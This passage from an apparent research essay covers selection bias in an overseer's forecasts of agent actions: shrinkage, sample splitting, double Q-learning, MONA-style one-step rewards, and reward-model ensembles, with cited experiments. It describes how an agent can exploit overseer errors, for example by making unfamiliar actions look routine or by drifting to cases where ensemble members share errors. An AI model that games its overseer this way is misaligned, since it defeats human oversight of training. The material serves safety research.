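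### Measuring the overseer's own noise

All these methods need an estimate of the noise. A histogram of forecasts can't provide one, because a wide spread could mean either that the actions differ a lot in value or that the overseer makes large errors.

One way to estimate the variance of the random error, η, is to repeat the forecasts. If the overseer scores each of several hundred actions twice, without remembering the first score, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates this variance. But both scores contain the same persistent error, δ, so it cancels out of the difference. A fixed reward model would therefore appear to have no noise, because it gives each action the same score both times.

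The overseer can detect both kinds of error by letting the agent take a sample of actions, recording how each task turns out, and fitting a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. The expected slope of this line is the reliability. Luck adds scatter to the outcomes but doesn't change the expected slope. If tasks succeed about half the time and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, 1,000 outcomes would give the slope a standard error of about 0.1. The overseer can sample high-forecast actions more often, because this doesn't change the average outcome at any given forecast.

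Using outcomes in this way need not bring back multi-step reward hacking. The overseer could collect outcomes from the reference policy, before the agent has learned any hacks in training, and then apply the same slope and intercept to every forecast, so that no action would be rewarded for its own outcome. The risk grows if the overseer keeps updating the correction during training and calculates it separately for increasingly narrow kinds of action. If a hack made the outcomes for one kind of action look excellent, the correction would raise the reward for that kind, much as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

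### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

As Deng and colleagues found, normal shrinkage lowers the largest estimates too much if a few options are truly outstanding. Mudd and colleagues designed Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage to handle this. It starts with a prior variance τ, estimated from past experiments, and replaces it for each new estimate f with

(f² + τ)/4.

The prior mean is zero. A larger estimate therefore gets a wider prior and keeps more of its value. With τ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the two methods give:

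| Forecast | Normal shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Mudd and colleagues first simulated experiments selected for statistically significant measured effects. With the right prior, normal shrinkage had no bias at any threshold, and hybrid shrinkage was somewhat less accurate. Normal shrinkage got worse as the true average effect moved away from the assumed zero, and with very heavy-tailed effects it was worse than no correction. Hybrid shrinkage was more robust in both cases.

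They also simulated experiments that had to pass on two metrics, though the analysis used only one. Normal shrinkage did worse as the two metrics became more correlated, but it was still less biased than the raw estimates. MONA has a similar structure, since an action's reward includes both its immediate reward and the forecast. If the immediate reward is informative about long-run value, the overseer should include it when calculating the posterior mean.

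The best evidence comes from 167 real experiments at Meta that the company later repeated on different samples. The table gives the average absolute difference from the repeated result, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 |
| Normal shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Normal shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Noise in the repeated results adds to the measured error with or without shrinkage, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. The difference between the two methods is less certain because there were only 167 experiments.

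An overseer should be careful about copying the hybrid method. Each experiment at Meta averaged over about 940 units, so very large errors were unlikely and a very large estimate usually meant a large effect. Averaging doesn't limit the errors in an overseer's forecasts in this way. If the overseer gives the misleading advertisement a forecast of 10, normal shrinkage in the table reduces this to 5, but hybrid shrinkage reduces it only to 9.62. Tweedie's formula could fail in the same way, because it assumes normal errors and would attribute a heavy tail in the forecasts to the true values. The overseer can tell whether actions with outstanding forecasts are really outstanding only by observing their outcomes.

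### Objections to relying on a prior

Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that people rarely have the information a prior requires. A "wrong-way reduction" is David Chapman's term for a "solution" that replaces a hard problem with one that is at least as hard. To correct estimates properly, a funder would need many past estimates and precise measurements of what each project achieved. Most charitable programmes have never been measured that way, and Smith thinks guessing the prior only makes an uninformed estimate look mathematical. He accepts that shrinking estimates towards a prior may be an excellent method where the data exist.

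An overseer of short computer tasks can have such data, because it makes thousands of similar forecasts and tasks like booking a restaurant succeed or fail within minutes. The objection is much stronger for actions whose effects take years to appear, such as choosing a research direction. Overseers also most need forecasts for these actions, because they can't wait for the outcome. Here, Christian Smith suggests comparing several different models and favouring projects that produce early feedback.

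Having some data still leaves the prior slightly wrong. Suppose the overseer uses a weight w in place of the correct ρ and a prior mean m′ in place of m. The remaining overestimate of an action with forecast f is then, on average,

(w − ρ)(f − m) + (1 − w)(m′ − m).

In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the winning forecast was 25 points above the mean, ρ was 0.5 and the uncorrected overestimate was 12.5 points. If the prior mean is right, a weight of 0.7 leaves an overestimate of 5 points and a weight of 0.3 leaves an underestimate of 5. Any weight between 0 and 1 would be closer to the truth than the raw forecast. If ρ were 0.8, the weight would have to be above 0.6 to help. A rough prior is therefore enough to reduce disappointment when forecasts are very noisy, which is when the correction matters most.

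Shrinking forecasts by the wrong amount matters more when the agent chooses between different kinds of action than when it chooses between similar ones. If the overseer shrinks its forecasts for unfamiliar actions too much, the agent will pass up good ones. Unless the overseer keeps testing some of these actions, it won't see how they turn out and so won't discover its mistake, which is known as the hot-stove effect.

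A different problem arises when a group of forecasts shares an error that the model omits. Suppose outside booking services have a true average value of 0, and the overseer's forecasts for them have a reliability of 0.2 but are all too high by 1. The forecasts then average 1, so if the overseer estimates a separate prior for this group from the forecasts alone, it will set the prior mean at 1. A forecast of 3 shrinks to 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, when the correct value is 0.4. Shrinkage has removed none of the shared error, because the error is now part of the prior mean. Shrinking towards the overall mean of 0 would have given 0.6, which is much closer.

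The overseer can correct this by estimating each group's prior mean from outcomes. About 100 outcomes would be enough to detect a shared error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a new kind of action with no outcomes yet, the overseer can look at how far its average forecasts were off for other groups and treat a shared error of that size as extra noise. This makes the estimates more cautious, but it doesn't show whether forecasts for the new group are too high or too low.

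Abram Demski makes a more fundamental objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), which withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian estimates defeat regressional Goodhart. The no-disappointment proof assumes that the prior is objectively correct. Statisticians often assume only realizability, which means that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, but the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses an overseer can write down. Demski thinks calibration is a better goal. A calibrated overseer adjusts its forecasts until those at any given level are right on average, even if its model is wrong. This corrects common errors but not errors in extreme forecasts, which the overseer has rarely been able to check. *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on limiting optimization, adds that optimal actions usually lie away from the cases where designers have data, so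 the agent depends most on the prior where there is least evidence for it.

Demski also argues that an agent can exploit a prior even when it includes the truth. Suppose the overseer is unsure what counts as a good result and gives the correct account a weight of 20%. An action that scores 0 on the correct account and 1 on all the others has an expected score of 0.8, which beats an action that scores 0.7 on every account. The agent therefore learns to take the first action, although it is worthless.

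Stuart Armstrong, whose work Demski was criticizing, replied that this depends on how the accounts treat a missing requirement. If the overseer knows that failing on any important point ruins the result, it can build this into every account. A booking on the wrong evening would then score badly on all of them, and a better restaurant could not make up for it. Demski agreed that such information helps, but doubted that it would fully solve the problem. He noted that accounts learned from the same data should mostly agree, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while failing the true one.

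An agent can also exploit unequal shrinkage by making unfamiliar actions look familiar. An unfamiliar action with a forecast of 3 earns a reward of 0.6, but it would earn 2.4 if the overseer mistook it for a familiar one. Training would therefore favour descriptions that make an action look routine. The overseer can make this harder by judging familiarity from records the agent can't alter, such as how many past tasks used the same website, rather than from the agent's own description.

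## Checking the chosen action with a separate forecast

Shrinkage depends on a prior, which the overseer may get wrong. If the overseer can forecast the chosen action's value again from new evidence, it can correct for selection without a prior.

Write f′_i = v_i + e′_i for the new forecast of action i. Suppose its error e′_i averages zero and is independent of the original forecasts. The average error for the chosen action is then

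E[e′_c] = Σ_i P(c = i) · E[e′_i | c = i] = 0.

The same kind of sum showed why the original forecast is too high, but here the choice is independent of e′_i, so e′_i still averages zero.

In the booking example, the outside service won with a forecast of 84, but independent new forecasts for it would average its true value of 70. In the example with 16 candidates and a reliability of one half, the winning forecast averages 75, and a new forecast for the same action would average 62.5. The posterior mean also averages 62.5, but the overseer has to know the prior to calculate it. The posterior mean is more accurate than a single new forecast, with a typical error of 7 points compared with 10. Combining the prior with both forecasts reduces the error to about 6 points.

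The check needs only one extra forecast, however many candidates there were, but that forecast must not influence the choice. Suppose the overseer makes new forecasts for three equally good finalists and picks the action with the highest new forecast. That forecast is then too high by 0.85σ_e on average, or 8.5 points here. Discarding every action that gets a low new forecast has a similar effect, as with the companies that launched only the changes that tested well.

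The new errors must also be independent of the old ones. In the normal model, if the two errors are equally large and have correlation r, a fraction r of the original overestimate remains. With r = 0.6, the new forecasts in the 16-candidate example would average 70, which is still 7.5 points too high. If a fixed reward model scores the same input twice, the errors are identical (r = 1), so the second score is useless as a check.

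Random errors mostly average out over a long training run anyway, so a separate forecaster is useful in training mainly if its persistent errors differ from the overseer's.

### Better valuations can mean worse choices

An overseer with a fixed amount of evidence can check the chosen action only by holding some of that evidence back from the choice. Statisticians call this sample splitting. Berman and colleagues show that it improves the reported estimate of the action's value but makes a wrong choice more likely.

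Suppose two actions differ in true value by Δ, and the error in the estimated difference between them is normal with standard deviation θ. The overseer picks the worse action with probability Φ(−Δ/θ), so its expected regret is

Δ Φ(−Δ/θ).

Choosing with only half of the evidence multiplies θ by √2. For example, suppose the actions are 10 points apart and the overseer has two independent forecasts for each, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It could average them, or it could choose with one forecast and report the other:

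| Method | θ | Expected regret | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both forecasts, then choose | 10 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Choose with one, report the other | 14.1 | 2.4 | 0 |

Splitting removes the overestimate but increases the regret by half. If the actions were equally good, splitting would do no harm.

Cross-fitting wastes less of the evidence. It uses one half to choose an option and the other half to estimate that option's value, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. If the halves lead to different choices, the average mixes the values of two options and may not be right for either.

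In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting removed bias from the reported value best when the options were similar. When the options differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was good enough. Choosing with all the data gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed at all. The same was true in a simulation they calibrated to experiments from Optimizely, an A/B testing platform.

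An overseer that can still gather evidence can mostly avoid this trade-off. It can use all its existing forecasts to choose an action, then make one new forecast for that action. With 16 candidates, this adds about 6% to the forecasting work.

### Forecasts trained on the highest of other forecasts

In the cases so far, selection inflates a forecast once. The inflation can build up if a system learns each forecast from the highest of its own later forecasts, as in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After seeing the reward r and the next situation s′, it moves this estimate towards

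r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum tends to pick an overestimated action, and the update passes the overestimate back to the action before it.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large this effect can be. They assumed that all n next actions are equally good and that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest of n such errors averages

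c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

Now suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal. Let q_k be the average estimate k steps before the goal, with q_0 = 1. If every update adds the full overestimate, then

q_k = γ(q_{k−1} + c) = γ^k + c(γ + γ² + … + γ^k).

The term γ^k is the true value, and the rest is accumulated overestimation. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is only 0.067, but at γ = 0.95 the estimates are far too high:

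| Steps from the goal | True value | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.25 |

The estimates rise with distance from the goal, so the agent would learn to move away from it. Thrun and Schwartz prove that this happens whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.94 here.

Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions exactly. Thrun and Schwartz expected little overestimation in games, where only a few moves are good, and more in navigation, where many moves are about equally useful. They tested six kinds of function approximator on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Even the best failed completely when γ was 0.98. One of the less successful approximators often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

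### The double estimator

In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed using separate estimates to choose the next action and to value it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep two tables of estimated values, A and B.
2. After each action, pick one of the tables at random to update. Suppose it is A.
3. Find the next action with the highest value in table A.
4. Look up that action's value in table B.
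5. Update table A using the value from B in place of the maximum.

If the random pick is B, the tables swap roles. The agent can use both tables to choose actions, so it isn't limited to half of its experience.

This method can underestimate. Table B gives an unbiased value for the action that A chose, provided the errors in the two tables are independent, but Q-learning needs the value of the best next action. If c is the chosen action and b the best one, the expected value from table B is

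E[v_c] = v_b − expected regret.

The estimate is therefore too low by exactly the expected regret. In the example with two actions 10 points apart, choosing with one forecast and valuing with the other gives an estimate that averages 2.4 points below the better action's value. If all the actions are equally good, the estimate is not too low.

Van Hasselt tested double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were above $22 with one schedule of learning rates and above $9 with another. Double Q-learning's estimates approached the correct values much faster and were not noticeably too low.

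In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly any closer to the true value than Q-learning's.

### Why one-step training does not compound the error

MONA rewards an action with r^I + r^A. If r^A comes from a fixed overseer, neither term contains a maximum over the agent's own estimates of later actions. Selection therefore inflates each forecast only once, and an overestimate at one step does not raise the forecasts for earlier steps. In the example above, selection would inflate the forecast ten steps from the goal by about 0.07, compared with 0.51 under Q-learning. The agent could still make a separate mistake at each of the ten steps, so regret can add up.

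This advantage depends on how the overseer makes its forecasts. If developers train a model to be the overseer, using its own highest forecast at the next step as the target for each forecast, the model would accumulate errors like those of Q-learning, and MONA would pass them on to the agent. The same errors could arise without training if the overseer values an action by imagining the possible next actions and assuming the agent will take the one that looks best.

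The overseer could instead average over the actions the agent would take next. This helps at first, but training on the forecasts makes the agent increasingly choose the actions with the highest forecasts, so the average moves towards the maximum. It would be safer to train the forecaster on recorded outcomes from the reference policy. These targets contain no forecasts, so no overestimate can pass from one forecast to the next. However, they measure how well the reference policy would continue, which may be worse than how the trained agent would.

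### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (October 2026) tested several of these corrections over many successive selections, by having language models improve their own instructions. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 test items. Under the simplest rule, called greedy acceptance, they kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. They reused the same selection items for up to 20 rounds and measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items.

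The main experiment, planned in writing before it began, used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions by answer type (TREC), identifying what bank customers want (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points, averaged over eight runs. The overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

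| Model and task | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, the selection score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. More items led to clearly better instructions only on TREC. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly.

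Hu and Tang explain the size of the effect with the same normal model that gives the overestimate for the best of N actions. They add a shared error because the loop compares all four new versions with the same current instruction. For versions accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and they observed 9.1. The errors on individual tasks were larger. On Banking77, for example, the model predicted 7.0 points and they observed 12.9.

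They also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version. A Bayesian rule, with a prior from earlier runs, accepted a version only if its posterior mean gain and its measured gain were both positive. Select-then-confirm chose the best version on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

The rules helped with isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. But neither rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

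On TREC with the 7B model, select-then-confirm ended with a gain 6.4 points smaller than greedy acceptance did. Over eight runs, it accepted 10 changes, one of them harmful, while greedy acceptance made 19, three of them harmful. This fits the trade-off Berman and colleagues describe, since choosing with 8 items and confirming with 8 leaves too little evidence for either.

Reusing the items also gave greedy acceptance some protection. Once a version that scored well by luck becomes the current instruction, later versions have trouble beating its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can block real improvements, but most later rewrites were harmful, so making acceptance harder often helped. When they drew new items every round in a small test, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16 but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. With three runs in each group, this result is only suggestive,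 but it is a reason to doubt that fresh evaluations at every step always lead to better results.

### A small set of untouched items

A separate check was much more successful as a way of reporting progress. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the nearly final one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for scoring candidates with 16 items. The table compares the resulting estimates of the gain across all 151 runs with 16 selection items, in percentage points:

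| Estimate of the gain | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage, using the loop's own data | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias, but it was off by up to 8.5 points for particular models and tasks. It could not correct the error all candidates shared through the current instruction. Using the untouched items removed the bias but left an error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2. Detecting a gain of a few points in a single run would take a few hundred items.

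The overstatement also appeared with a newer model and with established software. Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction and using 16 items, seemed to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, reported gains of 25 points on both tasks when it started from its own best result, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

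GEPA's reported gains were much smaller with 256 items than with 16, but its real gains were no larger. With 16 items, GEPA could consider about ten times as many candidates on the same budget. This is consistent with the earlier result that a larger pool can make up for noisier scores.

These experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters and improved only instructions, not agents that take actions. The errors came mainly from the choice of test items, so a new set of items had nearly independent errors. If an overseer's errors come from a mistaken belief, however, new test items will not change that belief.

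### When both forecasts share a wrong model

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that sample splitting can fail completely if both halves of the data lead to the same wrong model. In one of its examples, with numbers added here, a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose to 100 points at 98% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. Analysts test doses spread evenly over the range and fit a straight line through zero.

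The line predicts a benefit of 99 points at the maximum dose, so the analysts choose that dose, but its true benefit is zero. The model would pass an ordinary accuracy test, because its typical error across all doses is only about 8 points. A separate team then collects new data and fits its own straight line. With enough data, it gets the same line and confirms the prediction of 99. The two teams' random errors are independent, but both teams wrongly assumed that the curve was a straight line.

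A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Developers usually add regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme estimates when there is little data. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A, and people with more education find work more often in both. With so few people in A, it is hard to tell from the data whether education matters everywhere or only in B. Regularization can make the model attribute part of the effect to each explanation, so it predicts that people with little education would do better in A. A second model trained on new data would make nearly the same mistake. Sending these people to A would appear to raise employment but would actually have no effect.

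Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, set up so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and estimated the benefit with the same models. Using the method from one well-known study, they estimated gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Studies of real refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the false gains for some kinds of model but did not reliably remove them. They did not simulate models trained on entirely separate data, so the evidence against full splitting comes from the mathematical examples.

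The result does not show that refugee matching fails. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the original research teams developed estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. But the questionable method is common. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated the benefit of an optimized decision, 53 evaluated that benefit with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model used to make the decision.

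How much a second forecaster helps an overseer therefore depends on where the errors come from. If developers fit two reward models to separate sets of human ratings, the noise in the ratings will be independent, and one model can expose overestimates that the other learned from noise. But if the raters all mistake a certain advertisement for a booking confirmation, both models will learn to overrate it. Two language models trained on similar text could also share a misconception.

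Outcomes can provide a check that doesn't depend on either forecaster. Bastani and colleagues recommend inverse probability weighting, an established method that uses only cases where the recorded action matches the one the new policy would take, and gives more weight to actions that were unlikely. If the reference policy uses an outside reservation service in 10% of bookings, each of those outcomes counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known, but very noisy for rare actions. In the refugee simulation, it was too noisy to show whether the policy worked.

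An overseer could use such outcomes to audit the agent without adding them to its reward. But if developers kept adjusting the training until the audit looked good, they would also be selecting on the audit's errors, and would need new outcomes to learn how well the final agent performs.

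## Ensembles and conservative forecasts

An overseer can use a separate forecast to find out that an action was overrated, but only after the agent has chosen it. The overseer can also collect several forecasts of every action before the agent chooses, and combine them into one reward. Machine-learning researchers call such a group of forecasters an ensemble. Combining the forecasts removes some of the noise, and the overseer can lower the reward as a precaution where the forecasters disagree.

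### What averaging can remove

Suppose k forecasters score the same action. Each forecaster's error has variance σ_e², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

(1/k²) · [kσ_e² + k(k − 1)rσ_e²] = σ_e²(r + (1 − r)/k).

The first term in the square brackets comes from the forecasters' own variances and the second from the covariances between pairs. With r = 0.5, four forecasts leave 62.5% of the original variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below half.

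Each error in effect has two parts. All the forecasters share the first part, which has variance rσ_e², so averaging doesn't reduce it. The second part, with variance (1 − r)σ_e², differs between forecasters and averages out. The shared part is a misjudgment of one particular action, and it gives that action an unfair advantage over the others. An error that affects every candidate action equally, such as not knowing that the restaurant is nearly full, cancels when the agent compares actions.

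The table shows the effect of averaging forecasts with 16 candidates when a single forecast has σ_e = σ_v. The last two columns are in units of σ_v, and true value is measured from the mean.

| Forecasts averaged | Error variance left | True value of chosen action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four, r = 0.5 | 62.5% | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited, r = 0.5 | 50% | 1.44 | 0.72 |
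| Four, independent | 25% | 1.58 | 0.39 |

A group of k forecasters with correlation r is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, so four independent forecasters are better than any number with that correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of language models that act as judges.

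Random noise mostly averages out over a long training run, so asking the same language model for five forecasts of each action will mainly speed up learning. To change what the agent eventually learns, the ensemble needs members with different persistent errors, such as separately trained reward models.

In the normal model of training with a KL penalty, the agent's true performance rises by σ_v²/β whatever the persistent errors are. Averaging reward models leaves this gain unchanged but reduces both the overestimate, σ_δ²/β, and the KL divergence from the reference policy, (σ_v² + σ_δ²)/(2β²). If σ_δ = σ_v, averaging four reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers the overestimate by 37.5% and the divergence by 19%.

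*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that does not assume normally distributed errors. If a training procedure produces reward models that are right on average, an agent trained on the mean of n such models approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the procedure is biased, the agent approaches the performance of one trained on the biased reward, and running the procedure more times does not remove the bias.

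### Mean, minimum and penalized mean

The overseer does not have to take the average. Suppose three forecasters score the two best options in the booking task, and their averages match the earlier forecasts of 76 and 84:

| Action | True value | Three forecasts | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Book" | 80 | 74, 76, 78 | 76 | 74 | 74.4 |
| Go to the outside service | 70 | 70, 84, 98 | 84 | 70 | 72.6 |

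The agent goes to the outside service if it uses the mean, but clicks "Book" under either of the other rules because the forecasters disagree much more about the outside service. If all three had given that service 84, the agent would have chosen it under every rule in the table.

When all actions are equally hard to judge, the minimum is less precise than the mean. With five independent normal forecasts, the minimum has a variance of 0.45σ_e² and the mean 0.2σ_e². The minimum of five forecasts is even less precise than the mean of three. It is also too low by 1.16σ_e on average, but this does not affect the choice because the bias is the same for every action.

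The minimum does much better against rare, large errors. Suppose each of five forecasters is exact except that it independently misjudges 1% of actions, scoring them 10 when they are worthless. Among 1,000 candidates, the best action is worth about 3.2. There is a 62% chance that at least two forecasters misjudge the same action, which then has a mean score of at least 4 and usually ranks first. The median fails only if at least three forecasters misjudge the same action, which has a 1% chance of happening, and the minimum fails only if all five do. But the minimum can also rule out an excellent action because a single forecaster underrates it.

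These rules are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives them as approximations or limits of a single formula. A standard formula of this kind, for k forecasts, is

−τ log[(1/k) Σ exp(−f_j/τ)].

It approaches the mean when τ is very large and the minimum when τ is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. In the booking example, τ = 10 gives 78.3 for the outside service and 75.9 for "Book", so the agent still makes the worse choice. At τ = 5, the scores are 75.2 and 75.7, so the agent clicks "Book". The rules differ mainly in how much they penalize disagreement.

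The forecasters must also use the same scale. A reward model that learns from comparisons only has to get the differences between responses right, so one model may score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than another does. The minimum would then always be the lower-scoring model's score. Forecasts of the probability of success don't have this problem.

### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with a gold reward model and smaller proxies, but used five proxies instead of one. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and each proxy in the main experiment had 44 million. The five proxies learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. In half of the experiments, Coste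 and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels because human raters disagree about that often.

They compared the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, the results were:

- With correct labels, all three rules avoided any decline in the gold score and finished up to about 30% above the average single proxy.
- With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. The gold score eventually declined under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

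The percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, so the absence of a decline is the more informative result.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, preventing the decline took a KL penalty of 0.2 and resulted in a clearly lower gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the agent trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The agent trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some proxies overrated.

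The gold model both produced the labels and scored the results, so the only label errors were random reversals. Real raters may all prefer the same bad feature, and an ensemble trained on their ratings can learn to score that feature highly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models (trained them from scratch to predict general text) at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size. This let them compare ensembles whose five members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it and differed only in the later training on preferences.

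All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on the best of 16 responses. Eisenstein and colleagues also used one reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries and scored its choices with the others. At the largest model size, these choices averaged 2.88 when scored by the model that chose them, 2.63 by models with the same pretraining and 2.35 by models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore detected less than half of the overestimate that models with different pretraining did.

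The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting model. The ensembles contain five of the largest reward models, each with different pretraining.

| How the score was formed | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
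| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

With shared pretraining, the mean reached 87.3% and 80.5%, so different pretraining helped on both tasks. The cautious rules, the minimum and the penalized mean, both did slightly worse here than the plain mean. They did slightly better only for summaries scored by smaller reward models, where the ensemble members may have been noisier.

Reinforcement learning exposed the limits of these ensembles. With the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, even the ensemble with different pretraining eventually made summaries worse. Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits that every member encouraged:

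- About 8% of chat replies in the preference data contained lists. After training on the ensemble, about half did.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The members agreed about these responses, so a penalty for disagreement had no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to show appropriate uncertainty about borderline cases like those in their training data, but too little about cases far from that data. Optimization can move the agent to those distant cases, where all the members make the same extrapolation error.

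### How much newer judges agree in error

Shared errors are still a problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items with known answers. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges like them would not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On those items, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

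These were classifications, so the exact correlation may not apply to forecasts of long-run value. But if forecasters' errors had a similar correlation, their disagreement would understate their error, because the variance between members reflects only the part of the error they don't share, (1 − r)σ_e². With nine members and r = 0.39, an overseer that treated their errors as independent would estimate the error variance of their mean as 0.07σ_e², when it is actually 0.46σ_e². The mean's typical error would then be 2.6 times as large as the overseer thought.

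The overseer can't find r from the forecasts alone, since forecasters also agree when they are right. It has to compare their errors on actions whose outcomes it knows. Even then, a single average correlation may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes judges that fail together on cases in general from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases, and the second pattern would be hard to see in an average.

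*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in repeated rounds, with a new reward model each round, and found that different ways of combining the reward models performed similarly. Using larger reward models helped most when their scores were combined by taking the mean or the minimum. By the fourth round, these two methods performed nearly as well as a single reward model trained on the data from all the rounds. The models had only 70 and 160 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

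### Why a lower confidence bound can limit regret

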